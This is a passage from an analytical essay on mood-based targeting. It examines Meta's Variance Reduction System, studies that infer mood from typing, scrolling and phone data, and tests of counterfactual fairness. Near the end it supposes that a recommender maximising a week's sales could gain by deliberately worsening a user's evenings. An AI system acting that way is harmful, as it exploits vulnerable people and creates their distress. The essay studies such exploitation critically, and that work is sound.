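Tschantz describes other tests for people who can retrain the model. An auditor can train it with and without the protected attribute and compare the weight it gives to a suspected proxy. If a shop's model relies heavily on late-night visits without a mood score but much less with one, the late hour was probably standing in for mood. The test can mislead when two inputs contain the same information, because some methods split the weight between them, and each then looks like a proxy for the other. The auditor can also train the model once on data where the suspected proxy predicts the attribute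 and once on data altered so that it doesn't. If the model uses the proxy only in the first case, it does so because the proxy predicts the attribute.

Tschantz concludes that no single definition of a proxy is correct, and that banning everything that weakly qualifies as one would rule out almost all classification. Auditors therefore have to start with the proxies that have the largest effects.

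### Correcting who sees the advertisement

After an advertiser chooses an audience on Facebook, a separate delivery system decides who in that audience sees each advertisement. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran two job advertisements with the same Special Ad audience, which was roughly balanced between women and men. Women made up 72% of the people shown the advertisement for supermarket jobs, and men made up 66% of those shown the one for jobs in artificial intelligence. A perfectly balanced audience would not have prevented this skew.

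In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. It alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms used information related to sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to which users, and that this skewed the audiences for housing ads. The two sides settled immediately. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. It also gave up Special Ad Audiences for housing and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it launched in January 2023.

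The VRS compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the calculation. The eligible share of a group, such as women, is its share of all the advertising shown in the past 30 days to users who fit the advertiser's criteria. The delivered share is the group's share of the impressions (individual showings) of this particular advertisement. Their difference gives what the settlement calls variance:

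variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 60% of the impressions go to women, the variance is 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares.

The VRS makes its corrections through the auction that Meta runs whenever it has space for an advertisement. Each advertisement's score is the advertiser's bid, multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for quality. When the variance is too high, the VRS raises or lowers the bid for particular users. The component that chooses the adjustment receives the latest variance measurement and a user representation, but not the user's sex or race, and predicts which adjustment will reduce the variance. This can work only if the representation contains information about sex and race, so the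 correction depends on the same redundant encoding that made the deletion ineffective.

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements with a low enough variance. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% in 91.7% of them for sex and 81.0% for estimated race. The consulting firm Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, had issued five reports by the end of 2024. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Meta's civil rights chief, Austin (2023), announced that the first two confirmed compliance. Guidehouse recalculated coverage and matched Meta's figures, but it used aggregated data that Meta supplied. Meta also paid for the review, and Guidehouse ran no advertisements of its own.

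### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of their own advertisements, with the VRS active for one advertisement in each pair. They activated it by declaring that an advertisement for, say, golf or a hair product was for housing. Without the VRS, the variance for race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs testing race. With the VRS, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for gender was below 5% in 15 of its 18 pairs even without the VRS, so the system had less to correct.

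The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the VRS on. This may make those advertisements look somewhat closer to their target than they were. But the share of Black users in the hair advertisement's audience fell from 60–65% without the VRS to 43–44% with it, which is too large a change for the choice of baseline to explain.

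Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements, where no legal targets applied. When the researchers declared the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55–60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result without correction.

On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people with the VRS active, and each person reached cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair advertisement, both of the groups compared saw less of it, which Imana and colleagues call levelling down. They also tested an alternative, based on splitting the budget, that reached more people in every group, at lower cost than the VRS.

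The settlement's measure also had gaps. Upturn (2025), a civil rights research group, describes an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Its variance is zero because men and women received equal numbers of impressions. Coverage also gives a tiny campaign the same weight as a huge one. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements, assuming that housing campaigns vary in size similarly. They found that if Meta used its 19% allowance for race on the largest campaigns, 79% of all impressions would be exempt from the 10% limit. They do not claim that Meta did this, only that the terms would allow it.

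Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. On that date, Meta's public page on the VRS had no update later than December 2023, and it doesn't show whether Meta still runs the system. The closest evidence of what Meta does without a binding target is the test of job and credit advertisements, where the correction was weak.

### Measuring the outcome requires the attribute

The VRS reduced the skew in housing advertisements because it measured who saw them. Measuring this requires the information that unawareness removes. Users tell Facebook their sex, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and postcode with census statistics to give a probability for each racial group. Meta therefore checks for discrimination using postcode, one of the fields that the 2019 settlement removed from the audience tool.

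The company does not need to give this estimate to the system that chooses ads. The VRS uses group totals from a sample of the eligible audience, with a target size of 6,000, and adds random noise to protect individuals. A shop could similarly check its offers by measuring mood in a sample of visits, though a mood may pass before anyone measures it.

Errors in the estimate can make the targeting look much weaker than it is. In the imaginary shop with three signals, 89.6% of depleted visitors and 10.4% of calm ones see the impulse offer, a gap of 79 percentage points. Suppose an auditor labels visitors with a questionnaire that is right 80% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to the shop's signals. Only half of the visitors labelled depleted really are, because calm visitors are much more common. The auditor would find that 50% of the "depleted" group and 15% of the "calm" group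 saw the offer, a gap of 35 points, which is less than half the true gap. An auditor who knows the questionnaire's error rates can correct for this.

The auditor also has to choose an outcome that matches the harm. Housing and job advertisements are opportunities, so people lose out if a correction makes everyone see fewer of them. The aim with an exploitative offer is to show it to fewer people, so equal exposure can be the wrong target. The shop could reduce its variance to zero by showing the gadget to every visitor, but then all of the depleted visitors would see it instead of 89.6%.

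## What typing, scrolling, viewing and buying reveal about mood

The imaginary shop could exploit people's moods because each of its signals was right 80% of the time. Studies of how well real behaviour reveals mood have mostly used phones. Volunteers install an app that logs what they do and asks them several times a day how they feel. Researchers then train a model to predict the answers from the logs.

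Many of these studies score their models by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called AUC. For stress, this is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen moment of reported stress above a randomly chosen moment without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The shop's three signals together would score 0.94, and one of the weak signals, right 60% of the time, would score 0.60.

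A high score can mislead if the same people supplied both the training data and the test data, because the model may have learned to recognise the people instead of their moods. Testing on people who are not in the training data avoids this. A real shop falls between these two cases, since it has long histories of its regular customers but usually no record of how they felt.

### MoodScope's 93%

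LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *MoodScope*, logged how 32 iPhone users in China and the United States, most of them students, used their phones over two months. An app asked participants at least four times a day to rate their pleasure and activeness on five-point scales. Models then predicted each day's average rating from calls, texts, emails, apps, websites and locations, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within half a point. For pleasure, a model trained on everyone else's data was correct on 66% of days, while one trained on the person's own data was correct on 93%.

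The researchers also guessed each person's own average mood every day, without using any phone data, and were right 73% of the time. The model trained on other people's data was less accurate than this.

The 93% is well above 73%, but the test was lenient. The researchers trained each personal model on all of the person's days except one and tested it on that day, so the model usually had data from the day before and the day after. Each day's phone data also covered a three-day window, so neighbouring days shared much of their data. The inputs included the person's last two daily moods, which a shop would not have. The researchers also selected about 16 of the 128 inputs for each person, apparently by checking which ones reduced the error on the same held-out days. With only about 60 days per person, choosing inputs this way can make even random numbers look predictive.

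A model trained only on ten days of one person's data was right 40% of the time. Adding other people's data raised this to 72%, about the same as guessing the person's average mood.

### Why a person's average explains so much

People differ in how they usually feel and in how they use rating scales. If Anna's stress ratings are usually near 2 and Ben's are near 5, a model that can tell their phones apart will predict most ratings fairly well, even if it can't distinguish Anna's bad days from her good ones. The variation in a set of ratings splits into two parts:

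total variance = variance between people's averages + variance around each person's average

If 60% of the variance is between people, guessing each person's average explains that 60%. The same happens with yes/no questions. If Anna reports stress on 10% of days and Ben on 90%, always guessing "no" for her and "yes" for him is right 90% of the time.

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) report in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* that a person's own average explains more than 80% of the variation in mood in some datasets. They reviewed studies that predicted well-being from sensor data and found that about 77% did not compare their models with this baseline. They propose reporting "user lift", the error from guessing each person's average minus the model's error. MoodScope's general model would have a user lift of −7 percentage points, which means it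 does worse than guessing the average.

Starting symptom levels matter even for predicting change. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (2026) used phone data to predict how depression scores would change over two weeks, with an AUROC of 0.74. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the starting scores, possibly because people with high scores have more room to improve.

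Knowing how often a person is depleted on average can still be useful to a shop. The imaginary shop makes the impulse offer to anyone with more than a 30% chance of being depleted. If it learned that Anna is depleted on 40% of her visits, it would show her the offer on every visit, based on a trait rather than her state that day.

### Typing

Tired or agitated people may type more slowly, less evenly or with more mistakes. *DeepMood* (Cao et al., 2017) used typing rhythm, special keys such as backspace, and the phone's movements to predict whether a person's depression score was above a cut-off, with about 90% accuracy. The 20 participants, some of whom had bipolar disorder, were rated about once a week, so all of a person's typing sessions in a week had the same label. The model was trained on each person's earlier sessions and tested on their later ones. A model could therefore get most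 labels right by recognising who was typing, without detecting any change in mood.

*TapSense* (Ghosh et al., 2017) used a label closer to momentary mood. Over three weeks, 22 people typed on their phones and then reported whether they felt happy, sad, stressed or relaxed. Models trained separately for each person had an average AUC of 84%. The models also used patterns in the person's earlier reports, so typing alone did not produce that score.

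Typing corrections alone seem to be a weak signal of mood. In *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave 128 adults a custom phone keyboard for up to four weeks. Backspace made up 16.5% of daily key presses for people with mood disorders and 14.5% for healthy controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also sorted participants into groups with low, medium and high backspace rates. The medium group had higher depression ratings than the low group, and the high group had higher mania ratings but contained only nine people. The researchers had used participants' diagnoses to help choose the number of groups, which makes some association with symptoms more likely. The ratings came from a psychiatrist's assessments and measured how ill people were, not how they felt while typing.

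A keyboard app can record typing all day. Most online shops can record it only when a customer searches, logs in or fills in an address, which may amount to a few dozen key presses per visit. A social network with comments and private messages could collect far more.

### Scrolling and session times

The most impressive result for scrolling comes from a laboratory study, *Detecting Users' Emotional States during Passive Social Media Use* (Gebhardt et al., 2024), in which 29 people browsed a controlled social media feed while reporting their emotions. The model distinguished up to eight emotional states and reached a peak accuracy of 83% on a simpler classification of how people felt. It also performed well using behaviour alone, without physiological sensors. A commercial feed can record touches, scrolling and pauses in the same way. However, emotions provoked by a series of selected images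 may be much easier to detect than a mood someone brings to the app after work, and the model may partly be detecting how people handle different kinds of image.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 people, mostly students, as they used their own social media feeds for a week. An app on their phones logged when they opened and closed social media apps, and afterwards they reported how much they regretted the session. Regret is relevant to exploitation, even though it isn't a mood, because it shows whether people stand by what they did. Only about 20% of the variation in regret was between people, and the rest was between sessions by the same person.

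The researchers collected 1,445 sessions and tried to predict, before each one began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. The phone data included the time of day, screen time, switches between apps and the gap since the last session. The model's average AUC was 0.732 for people who had also supplied training data and 0.536 for new people.

The higher figure probably overstates what a feed could do with the same data. Ahmed and colleagues split each person's sessions at random, so sessions from the same day often ended up in both training and test data. The most important input was the previous day's screen time, which is the same for every session on a given day. A model could use it to identify sessions from the same day and predict regret in some of Tuesday's sessions from regret in the others, which a feed can't do because it has to predict regret in advance.

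Individual results also varied widely around the average. The AUC was at least 0.70 for five of the 21 people and reached 0.957 for one. A few of these estimates rest on very few sessions, but the 0.957 estimate used 41 test sessions. If the pattern holds in larger samples, a feed may be able to detect vulnerable moments in some users but infer almost nothing about most.

Regret was only weakly related to session length, which every feed records, and much more strongly related to staying longer than intended. Feeds don't directly record how long people intended to stay, though they may be able to roughly infer it from people's habits. People also regretted night sessions more than daytime ones, even after the researchers accounted for night sessions being longer.

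### What people view, post and buy

In MoodScope, phone calls and app categories appeared most often in the final personal models. But the first input the method selected to predict pleasure was more often related to emails or texts, and was an app category for only one participant. A shop has little data on which other apps its customers use, and less on whom they call.

Ahmed and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 34,000 phone screenshots that found regret was highest when people strayed from what they had opened the app to do, including when recommendations drew them away. A video service records what people watch, so it can detect when somebody searches for a repair guide and is still watching suggested clips an hour later. This is evidence about the person's control over their viewing, which may or may not be related to low mood.

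Posts can be much more direct evidence of mood. In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported that a leaked document by two Facebook executives in Australia described how the company could monitor posts and photos in real time to work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". The document covered users as young as 14 and described how young people's feelings changed over the week.

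Facebook denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the work to target ads. It admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review process.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. For example, she said that when a girl deleted a selfie, advertisers could treat it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

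These accounts conflict, and none of them includes a test of how accurately Facebook could detect a teenager's feelings. Facebook's denial also doesn't rule out a weaker practice than the one Wynn-Williams described. Aggregated data could show that teenagers tend to feel low on certain evenings, and an advertiser could time a campaign for those evenings without knowing how any individual felt.

The selfie example also shows how a recommender might exploit mood without a mood variable. If girls who have just deleted a photo click on beauty advertisements more often than usual, and the behavioural history includes the deletion, a model trained on clicks can learn to show them those advertisements then. It is not known whether Meta's models have done so.

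Shops record purchases more reliably than any other signal, but the studies in this section offer the least evidence about how purchases relate to mood. None of them matched a shop's purchase records with customers' reports of how they felt when they bought. Gambling companies keep especially detailed spending records, including deposits made straight after a loss, and a later section examines how one company used such data.

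### Tests on later moments and new people

Several studies from 2026 used stricter tests. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026) followed 133 adults in the St Louis area for two weeks. Five times a day, participants rated four negative feelings, such as worry and frustration, and four positive ones. Their phones recorded location, calls and screen use. The researchers tested their models on each person's last four surveys and trained them only on earlier data.

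Predicting each person's average rating every time explained 40% of the variation in negative feelings and 36% in positive ones. A model that combined this average with phone data and earlier ratings explained 45% for negative feelings but did no better than the average for positive ones. Phone data without earlier ratings did not beat the person's average. For negative feelings, earlier ratings alone did not beat it either. The 45% may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried 12 versions of the phone data and reported the one with the lowest error on the test surveys.

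Zhu and colleagues also examined each signal separately. Every association with mood was weak, at less than 0.06, where 1 is a perfect relationship. The statistically significant ones involved calls, places and time at work. None involved screen use, the phone signal in their study most like what a feed can log.

Smartwatch and location data improved predictions even less in a study of 242 outpatients in Berlin with conditions such as depression and anxiety disorders. Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, used these data to predict how bad patients felt on a seven-point scale. On each patient's later ratings, the best model was off by an average of 0.596 points, compared with 0.600 for guessing the patient's own average. For 24 patients whose data the researchers had kept out of training, models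 with no personal data explained almost none of the variation in ratings.

*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that watch data weakly predicted some aspects of mood in new people. The researchers trained models on heart rate, movement, noise and sleep data from 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. The models predicted the answers to 12 of 15 questions better than chance, including questions about sadness, stress and energy. Scores for those 12 were between 0.54 and 0.59. The models could not detect happiness or loneliness.

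Some of that signal may have come from differences between people. One of the most useful inputs was an estimate of the energy the body burns at rest. This differs between men and women, and Akre-Bhide and colleagues suggest the models may have been inferring sex from it. But strong feelings were easier to detect. When the researchers compared only "not at all" sad with "extremely" sad, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.71.

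*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) allows comparison of several kinds of test within one dataset. It contains 53,139 reports from 282 students at a Korean university, collected in 2020, 2021 and 2022, with data from their phones and wristbands. The models predicted whether ratings of pleasantness, arousal, stress and disturbance were high or low. The best models averaged 0.598 on later reports from people in the training data. This test split ratings at each person's own median, so knowing someone's usual level helped little. The average was 0.568 on new people from the same year and 0.542 on data from a different year. The score for stress fell furthest, from 0.627 to 0.525. The yearly groups differed in their participants, devices and procedures, so the fall does not measure how quickly such models go out of date.

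An earlier multi-year dataset, GLOBEM, provides similar reason for caution. It covers 497 people at one American university, and in its creators' tests, models for detecting depression performed close to chance on datasets they had not seen. As Zhang and colleagues note, GLOBEM used weekly or end-of-term measures, so it tests whether models transfer to new datasets more than whether they can detect passing moods.

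*Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) reports a much better result. Its system classified students' moods as positive, neutral or negative in six countries and scored 0.744 on people who were not in the training data. The system learns some patterns from all the countries together and others separately in each country, where the available sensors differ. The simplest version scored between 0.553 and 0.627, depending on how long it was trained, and two other methods scored near 0.5.

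The result is an important exception, but it needs to be replicated. The data came from only 167 people, and the system had always trained on other students from the same country. The labels were absolute, not relative to each student's usual mood, so a model could also gain by working out which students are generally cheerful. The phone data for each report covered the five minutes before and after it, whereas a shop has to choose its offer before it sees what the customer does next.

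| Study | Score on people in the training data | Score on new people | Would a shop or feed have the signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiKamWa and colleagues | 93% correct (own average: 73%) | 66% correct | Only for its own site or app |
| Zhu and colleagues, negative feelings | 45% of variation (own average: 40%) | Not tested | Some, if its app tracks location |
| Hammelrath and colleagues | 52% of variation (own average: 51%) | About 0% without personal data | Few |
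| Akre-Bhide and colleagues | Not tested | AUROC 0.54–0.59 on 12 questions | Almost none |
| Zhang and colleagues | AUROC 0.598 | AUROC 0.568, or 0.542 in another year | Few |
| Ahmed and colleagues, phone data | AUC 0.732 | AUC 0.536 | Time of day and gaps between visits |
| Kalpande and colleagues | Not tested | AUROC 0.744 | Touches and some app activity |

### What these scores would be worth to the shop

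The sceptical reading is that ordinary behaviour barely reveals a passing mood, and that most of the early success came from recognising individuals rather than their moods. Suppose the imaginary shop had a model that gives each visitor a depletion score, and that the scores form bell curves of equal width for calm and depleted visitors. With an AUROC of 0.57, about what EmoPhone's models achieved on new people, the shop would almost never have reason to change its offer. It would show the gadget to 2% of depleted visitors and 1% of calm ones, and recover less than 1% of the value of knowing mood. At 0.60 it would recover about 1%, and at 0.74 about a fifth. The three signals in the original example recovered 72%, but they revealed mood far better than anything in these studies.

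If real shops are in the same position, deleting a mood score does more good than the earlier example suggested, because a score based on customers' own reports of their feelings would contain information the shop could not easily reconstruct. In Zhu and colleagues' study, phone data gave better predictions than the person's average mood only when the model also had earlier mood ratings, so a company that deleted those ratings would lose the improvement.

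But the conclusion depends on the payoffs. If the ordinary household item earned €0.42 per showing instead of €0.50, the shop would earn more by showing the gadget to anyone with more than a 22% chance of being depleted. Since the average visitor has a 20% chance, even weak evidence would often change the offer. With an AUROC of 0.60, the shop would show the gadget to 44% of depleted visitors and 30% of calm ones, and gain about 10% of what it would gain from knowing each visitor's mood. When a recommender ranks thousands of products, the top ones will often be nearly tied.

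Average scores are also a poor guide to extreme states, which may matter most for exploitation. Extreme sadness may change how someone shops much more than slight sadness does, and Akre-Bhide and colleagues' results suggest that it is easier to detect.

### What a conversion model might learn instead

A conversion model only has to learn which behaviour tends to come before a purchase, not how people would answer a mood survey. A customer may buy a gadget because she is worn out and still tell a researcher that she feels fine.

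In Zhu and colleagues' study, the best model explained only about 8% of the variation in negative feelings that each person's average left unexplained. Noise in the survey answers accounts for only part of this shortfall. The consistency of people's answers from one moment to the next was 0.64 for negative feelings and 0.69 for positive ones, where 1 would be perfect, so roughly a third of the moment-to-moment variation was noise that no model could predict.

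Conversion models also learn from far more outcomes. EmoPhone's 53,139 reports are a lot for a mood study, but a large platform can record more purchases and clicks than that in a day. Suppose 5% of visits of a certain kind end in a purchase. After 10,000 such visits, the shop can estimate the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and after 10 million, to within about 0.01. With that much data, a model can detect differences in buying behaviour that would be too small to detect in a study of 200 people.

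More data make a model's estimates more precise, but they cannot add information about mood that the signals lack. If fast scrolling is only slightly more common among depleted people, data from ten million visits will measure that difference precisely, but it will still be small. More data would therefore help most if the studies failed because they had too few people or summarised behaviour too crudely, for example as total screen time per hour. They would help much less if the behaviour itself contains little trace of mood. Akre-Bhide and colleagues consider small samples one reason why models do poorly on new people, but the studies here do not show how much difference larger samples would make.

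The commercial evidence is indirect. The gains that Meta and ByteDance report suggest recent behaviour helps to predict sales. It might help because it reflects the customer's mood, but there are simpler explanations. For example, someone who has just looked at three tents probably wants a tent. In the Digitec Galaxus experiment, none of the purchase model's main inputs was an obvious sign of mood.

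The reply has another problem. A pattern that predicts impulsive purchases but doesn't match any feelings people report may reflect something other than an emotional state, such as payday.

A company could ask a small sample of customers how they feel during a visit, then check whether the same person receives different offers, and buys different things, on better and worse days. It could also probe the recommender's user representation, which may contain more information about mood than the hand-made summaries in these studies. Outside researchers cannot do either without the company's logs.

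## How a passing mood differs from sex or race

Most methods for finding and removing bias in algorithms were designed for attributes like sex and race. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) warns against treating all attributes alike, and separates terms that researchers often use as synonyms. Demographic attributes describe a population, protected attributes are those the law singles out, and sensitive attributes are private. Genetic data, for example, are sensitive but not demographic, and so is a bad mood.

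Clara, a regular customer of the imaginary shop, visits every evening for a week. On Tuesday she has quarrelled with her partner, and on Friday she has worked a double shift. The other five evenings are calm. The shop has deleted its mood score, but its remaining signals (late hour, fast scrolling, slow typing) still identify both bad evenings, so it shows her the gadget on those two evenings and the household item on the other five.

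### What Clara's week changes for an auditor

The researchers who tested Facebook's audience tools could take voters' gender from public records. No public record shows who was depleted on a given evening, so an auditor has to ask people at the time, and their answers will be noisy. A shop that never asked customers about their mood can't check last year's offers for exploitation the way a bank can still check last year's loans for racial disparities.

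People can usually tell a company their sex or age, but Clara may realise only on Saturday how worn out she was on Friday. Protections that depend on customers reporting their emotional state will therefore miss many of the people who need them. But her bad moods pass, so on Wednesday she can set rules for Friday, such as a spending limit or a block on countdown offers.

Changes in mood also help the auditor. Clara's mood changes four times during the week, so the shop's log shows what she saw in both states. Her sex stays the same, so finding out how the shop would treat her as a man means comparing her with other people or relying on a model. Comparing men with women would also miss any targeting by mood, because both groups could see the gadget equally often while the shop timed it to each person's worst evenings.

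Fairness research often treats sensitive attributes as fixed. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) assumes, for simplicity, that they never change. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) instead attaches a time to each person's group membership, which allows for a job applicant who is older when reapplying or a bank customer who pays from another continent while travelling. An auditor could record mood in the same way, though it would need updating far more often.

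Mood also changes what people want, so treating them the same whatever their mood is a poor goal. If Clara has just quarrelled with her spouse, she may want flowers, and a shop that shows them to her helps her. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) imagines a firm that raises the price of flowers because the buyer has just had such a fight. Equal treatment would rule out both responses, although only the higher price works against the buyer.

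Finally, a recommender can cause the state it profits from. A feed that keeps Clara up until two in the morning on Monday can leave her exhausted on Tuesday, whereas no advertisement can change her race. If the shop shows the gadget only on her bad evenings, it earns an average of 5 × 0.50 + 2 × 1.20 = €4.90 from her in a week. Each calm evening turned into a bad one would add €0.70. A system trained to maximise the whole week's sales would therefore gain by making her evenings worse, if it had any means of doing so, but a model that predicts only the next sale would not. To detect this, an auditor would have to assign people at random to different recommenders for weeks and compare their moods, because comparing offers on a given evening can't show whether the recommender caused the mood.

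### Would she have seen it on a calm day?

The natural test for the shop is whether it would have shown the same person, with the same lasting tastes, the same offer on a calm day. This test adapts a definition from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017). They imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to like them. People of a certain race also tend to like red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer fails the test if a driver's premium would have been different had they been of another race and just as aggressive, allowing for any resulting change in their choice of car. It can fail even if it never recorded anyone's race.

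For Clara on a bad evening, the condition is:

P(O_calm = o | b, x, depleted) = P(O_depleted = o | b, x, depleted), for every offer *o*

*b* stands for her lasting tastes and *x* for what the shop observed that evening. O_depleted is the offer she gets, and O_calm is the offer she would have got if she had been calm, with her typing, scrolling and hour of visit changing accordingly. The corresponding condition for calm evenings swaps the two states.

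Demographic parity is a simpler test that compares totals. Applied to mood, it requires the shop to show the gadget on the same share of bad evenings as calm ones. A shop can pass this and fail the within-person test. Suppose another customer, Leo, buys on impulse when he is relaxed and ignores offers when he is worn out. A model trained on sales would learn to do the following:

| Customer | Bad evenings with the gadget | Calm evenings with the gadget |
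|---|---|---|
| Clara | 2 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Leo | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| Both | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The totals match, although each customer's offers depend entirely on mood. Averaging each person's change would also hide this dependence, because Clara's rise of 100 percentage points cancels Leo's fall of 100. The auditor has to average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction.

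The reverse can also happen. In this version, Omar has five bad evenings a week and collects gadgets, so the shop shows him a gadget every day, while Clara never sees one.

| Customer | Bad evenings with the gadget | Calm evenings with the gadget |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Omar | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Both | 5 of 7 (71%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

The shop now fails demographic parity by a wide margin, but neither customer's offers change with mood.

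Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two tests amount to the same thing. Their proof that passing the counterfactual test guarantees parity assumes that people's hidden traits are unrelated to the protected attribute. They defend this assumption for race on the grounds that a person's underlying merit would otherwise depend on race. The assumption is much less plausible for mood, and it fails in the second table, where the customer who likes gadgets also has most of the bad evenings.

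For the other direction, they let the analyst choose a causal model that suits the predictor. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that a convenient model says nothing about the real causes, and gives a counterexample that carries over to the shop. Suppose the shop knows each visitor's mood and tries to cancel its effect on scrolling speed:

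score = (speed − average speed in that state) / standard deviation in that state

If speeds follow a bell curve in each state, the scores have the same distribution in both, so any rule based on them satisfies parity. But Clara may scroll faster than almost anyone when calm and at an average speed when depleted. Her score then changes with her mood, and her offers can too. How often this happens depends on how strongly people's calm and depleted speeds are correlated.

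Nobody can observe that correlation for race, because no one appears in the data as a member of both groups. Clara's log contains both states, so her own history provides evidence that an auditor of racial bias never has. This evidence is imperfect, because more than her mood changed between Tuesday and Wednesday. The auditor needs many evenings, matched for factors such as the day of the week and the time since payday.

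The test also depends on when the imagined calm begins. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) defines fairness as the absence of an effect from changing a perceived attribute at a particular time. If Clara becomes calm only as she opens the shop, the quarrel has still happened, so a shop that learned of it from her messages and always showed her the gadget after a quarrel would pass. The same shop fails if she is imagined as calm since breakfast, because then there was no quarrel. Kusner and colleagues favour this second reading, since they argue that the causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too, giving a mother's race as an example.

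Even under the broader reading, an audit can miss exploitation that is timed by the day of the week. *Making Vulnerability* (Tseng, 2025) recounts that in 2013 the marketing firm PHD claimed women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised advertisers to reach them then. An advertiser who followed this advice would show every woman the same advertisement on Mondays, whatever her mood. An auditor who compared a woman's good and bad Mondays would find no difference in the advertising she saw, and would have to compare Mondays with other days to detect the targeting.

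### Tonight's mood and lasting distress

Suppose that Omar doesn't collect gadgets after all. The shop has deleted its evening signals, but it can still estimate from long purchase histories how often each regular customer is depleted. For Clara this is two evenings in seven, or 29%, just below the 30% at which the gadget starts to earn more than the household item. For Omar it is 71%. The gadget would earn an average of €0.49 per showing from Clara and €0.91 from Omar, against €0.50 for the household item. So the shop shows the gadget to Omar every evening and never to Clara, as in the second table.

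This shop passes the within-person test even though it aims its worst offer at a man who is depleted most of the time. This kind of targeting may also be the more realistic danger, because in the phone studies people's usual mood was much easier to predict than their mood at a given moment.

*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) draws on a philosophical classification that separates short-term from enduring vulnerability. An unpleasant incident at work may leave someone easily hurt for a few days, while an illness can leave them vulnerable for months or years. Clara's two evenings are an example of short-term vulnerability, and Omar's week is closer to the enduring kind.

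Clara would benefit if the shop ignored the hour, scrolling and typing of her current visit, or delayed countdown offers until the next day. Omar would gain little from a delay, because his next day will probably be bad too. Ignoring the signals from his current visit could even hurt him, because the shop shows him the gadget on all seven evenings when it relies on his history, but would show it only on his five bad evenings if it had accurate signals.

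Protecting Omar means limiting how often anyone sees such offers, or changing the offers, for instance by allowing refunds. An auditor would look for the problem by comparing customers who have similar tastes but differ in how often they are depleted. The methods developed for sex and race are useful for this because lasting distress is fairly stable and can leave traces throughout a person's history.

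### Vulnerability that sellers find, and vulnerability they create

Consumer law has tended to treat vulnerable people as a separate group, such as children or people with a mental illness. Calo argues that digital selling breaks down this division. A consumer who usually acts sensibly may be briefly vulnerable, perhaps after a long day at work or after making a hundred decisions that day. A firm could count the decisions she makes on her phone and approach her when the number is high.

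That example relies on the idea, popular at the time, that making decisions uses up a limited supply of willpower. Large replication studies have since found little or no such effect, so the number of decisions someone has made may be a poor guide to how easy they are to exploit. Calo's wider argument depends only on the weaker claim that people are easier to exploit at some times than at others.

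Helberger and colleagues describe vulnerability as a product of digital markets. Companies run constant experiments on their own apps, keep whatever increases spending, and learn more about each customer the longer the customer stays. One of their examples is Pokémon Go, which tracks where players are and how they play. Its developer, Niantic, can vary which creatures appear and when it discounts the items needed to catch or hatch them. In their account, this relationship makes players vulnerable, even those who had no particular weakness at the start.

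They also distinguish actual vulnerability from potential vulnerability. A company that holds a profile of what persuades Clara makes her potentially vulnerable even if it never uses the profile. This supports deleting mood scores as a precaution, but the same reasoning applies to her behavioural history.

If everybody is vulnerable, the word no longer distinguishes those who most need protection, as critics of universal theories of vulnerability have complained. Helberger and colleagues answer that everyone can become vulnerable, but not equally or in the same way. Their examples show how companies could create vulnerability, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require following individuals over time, which the within-person test attempts to do.

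### Why a long visit can mean two things

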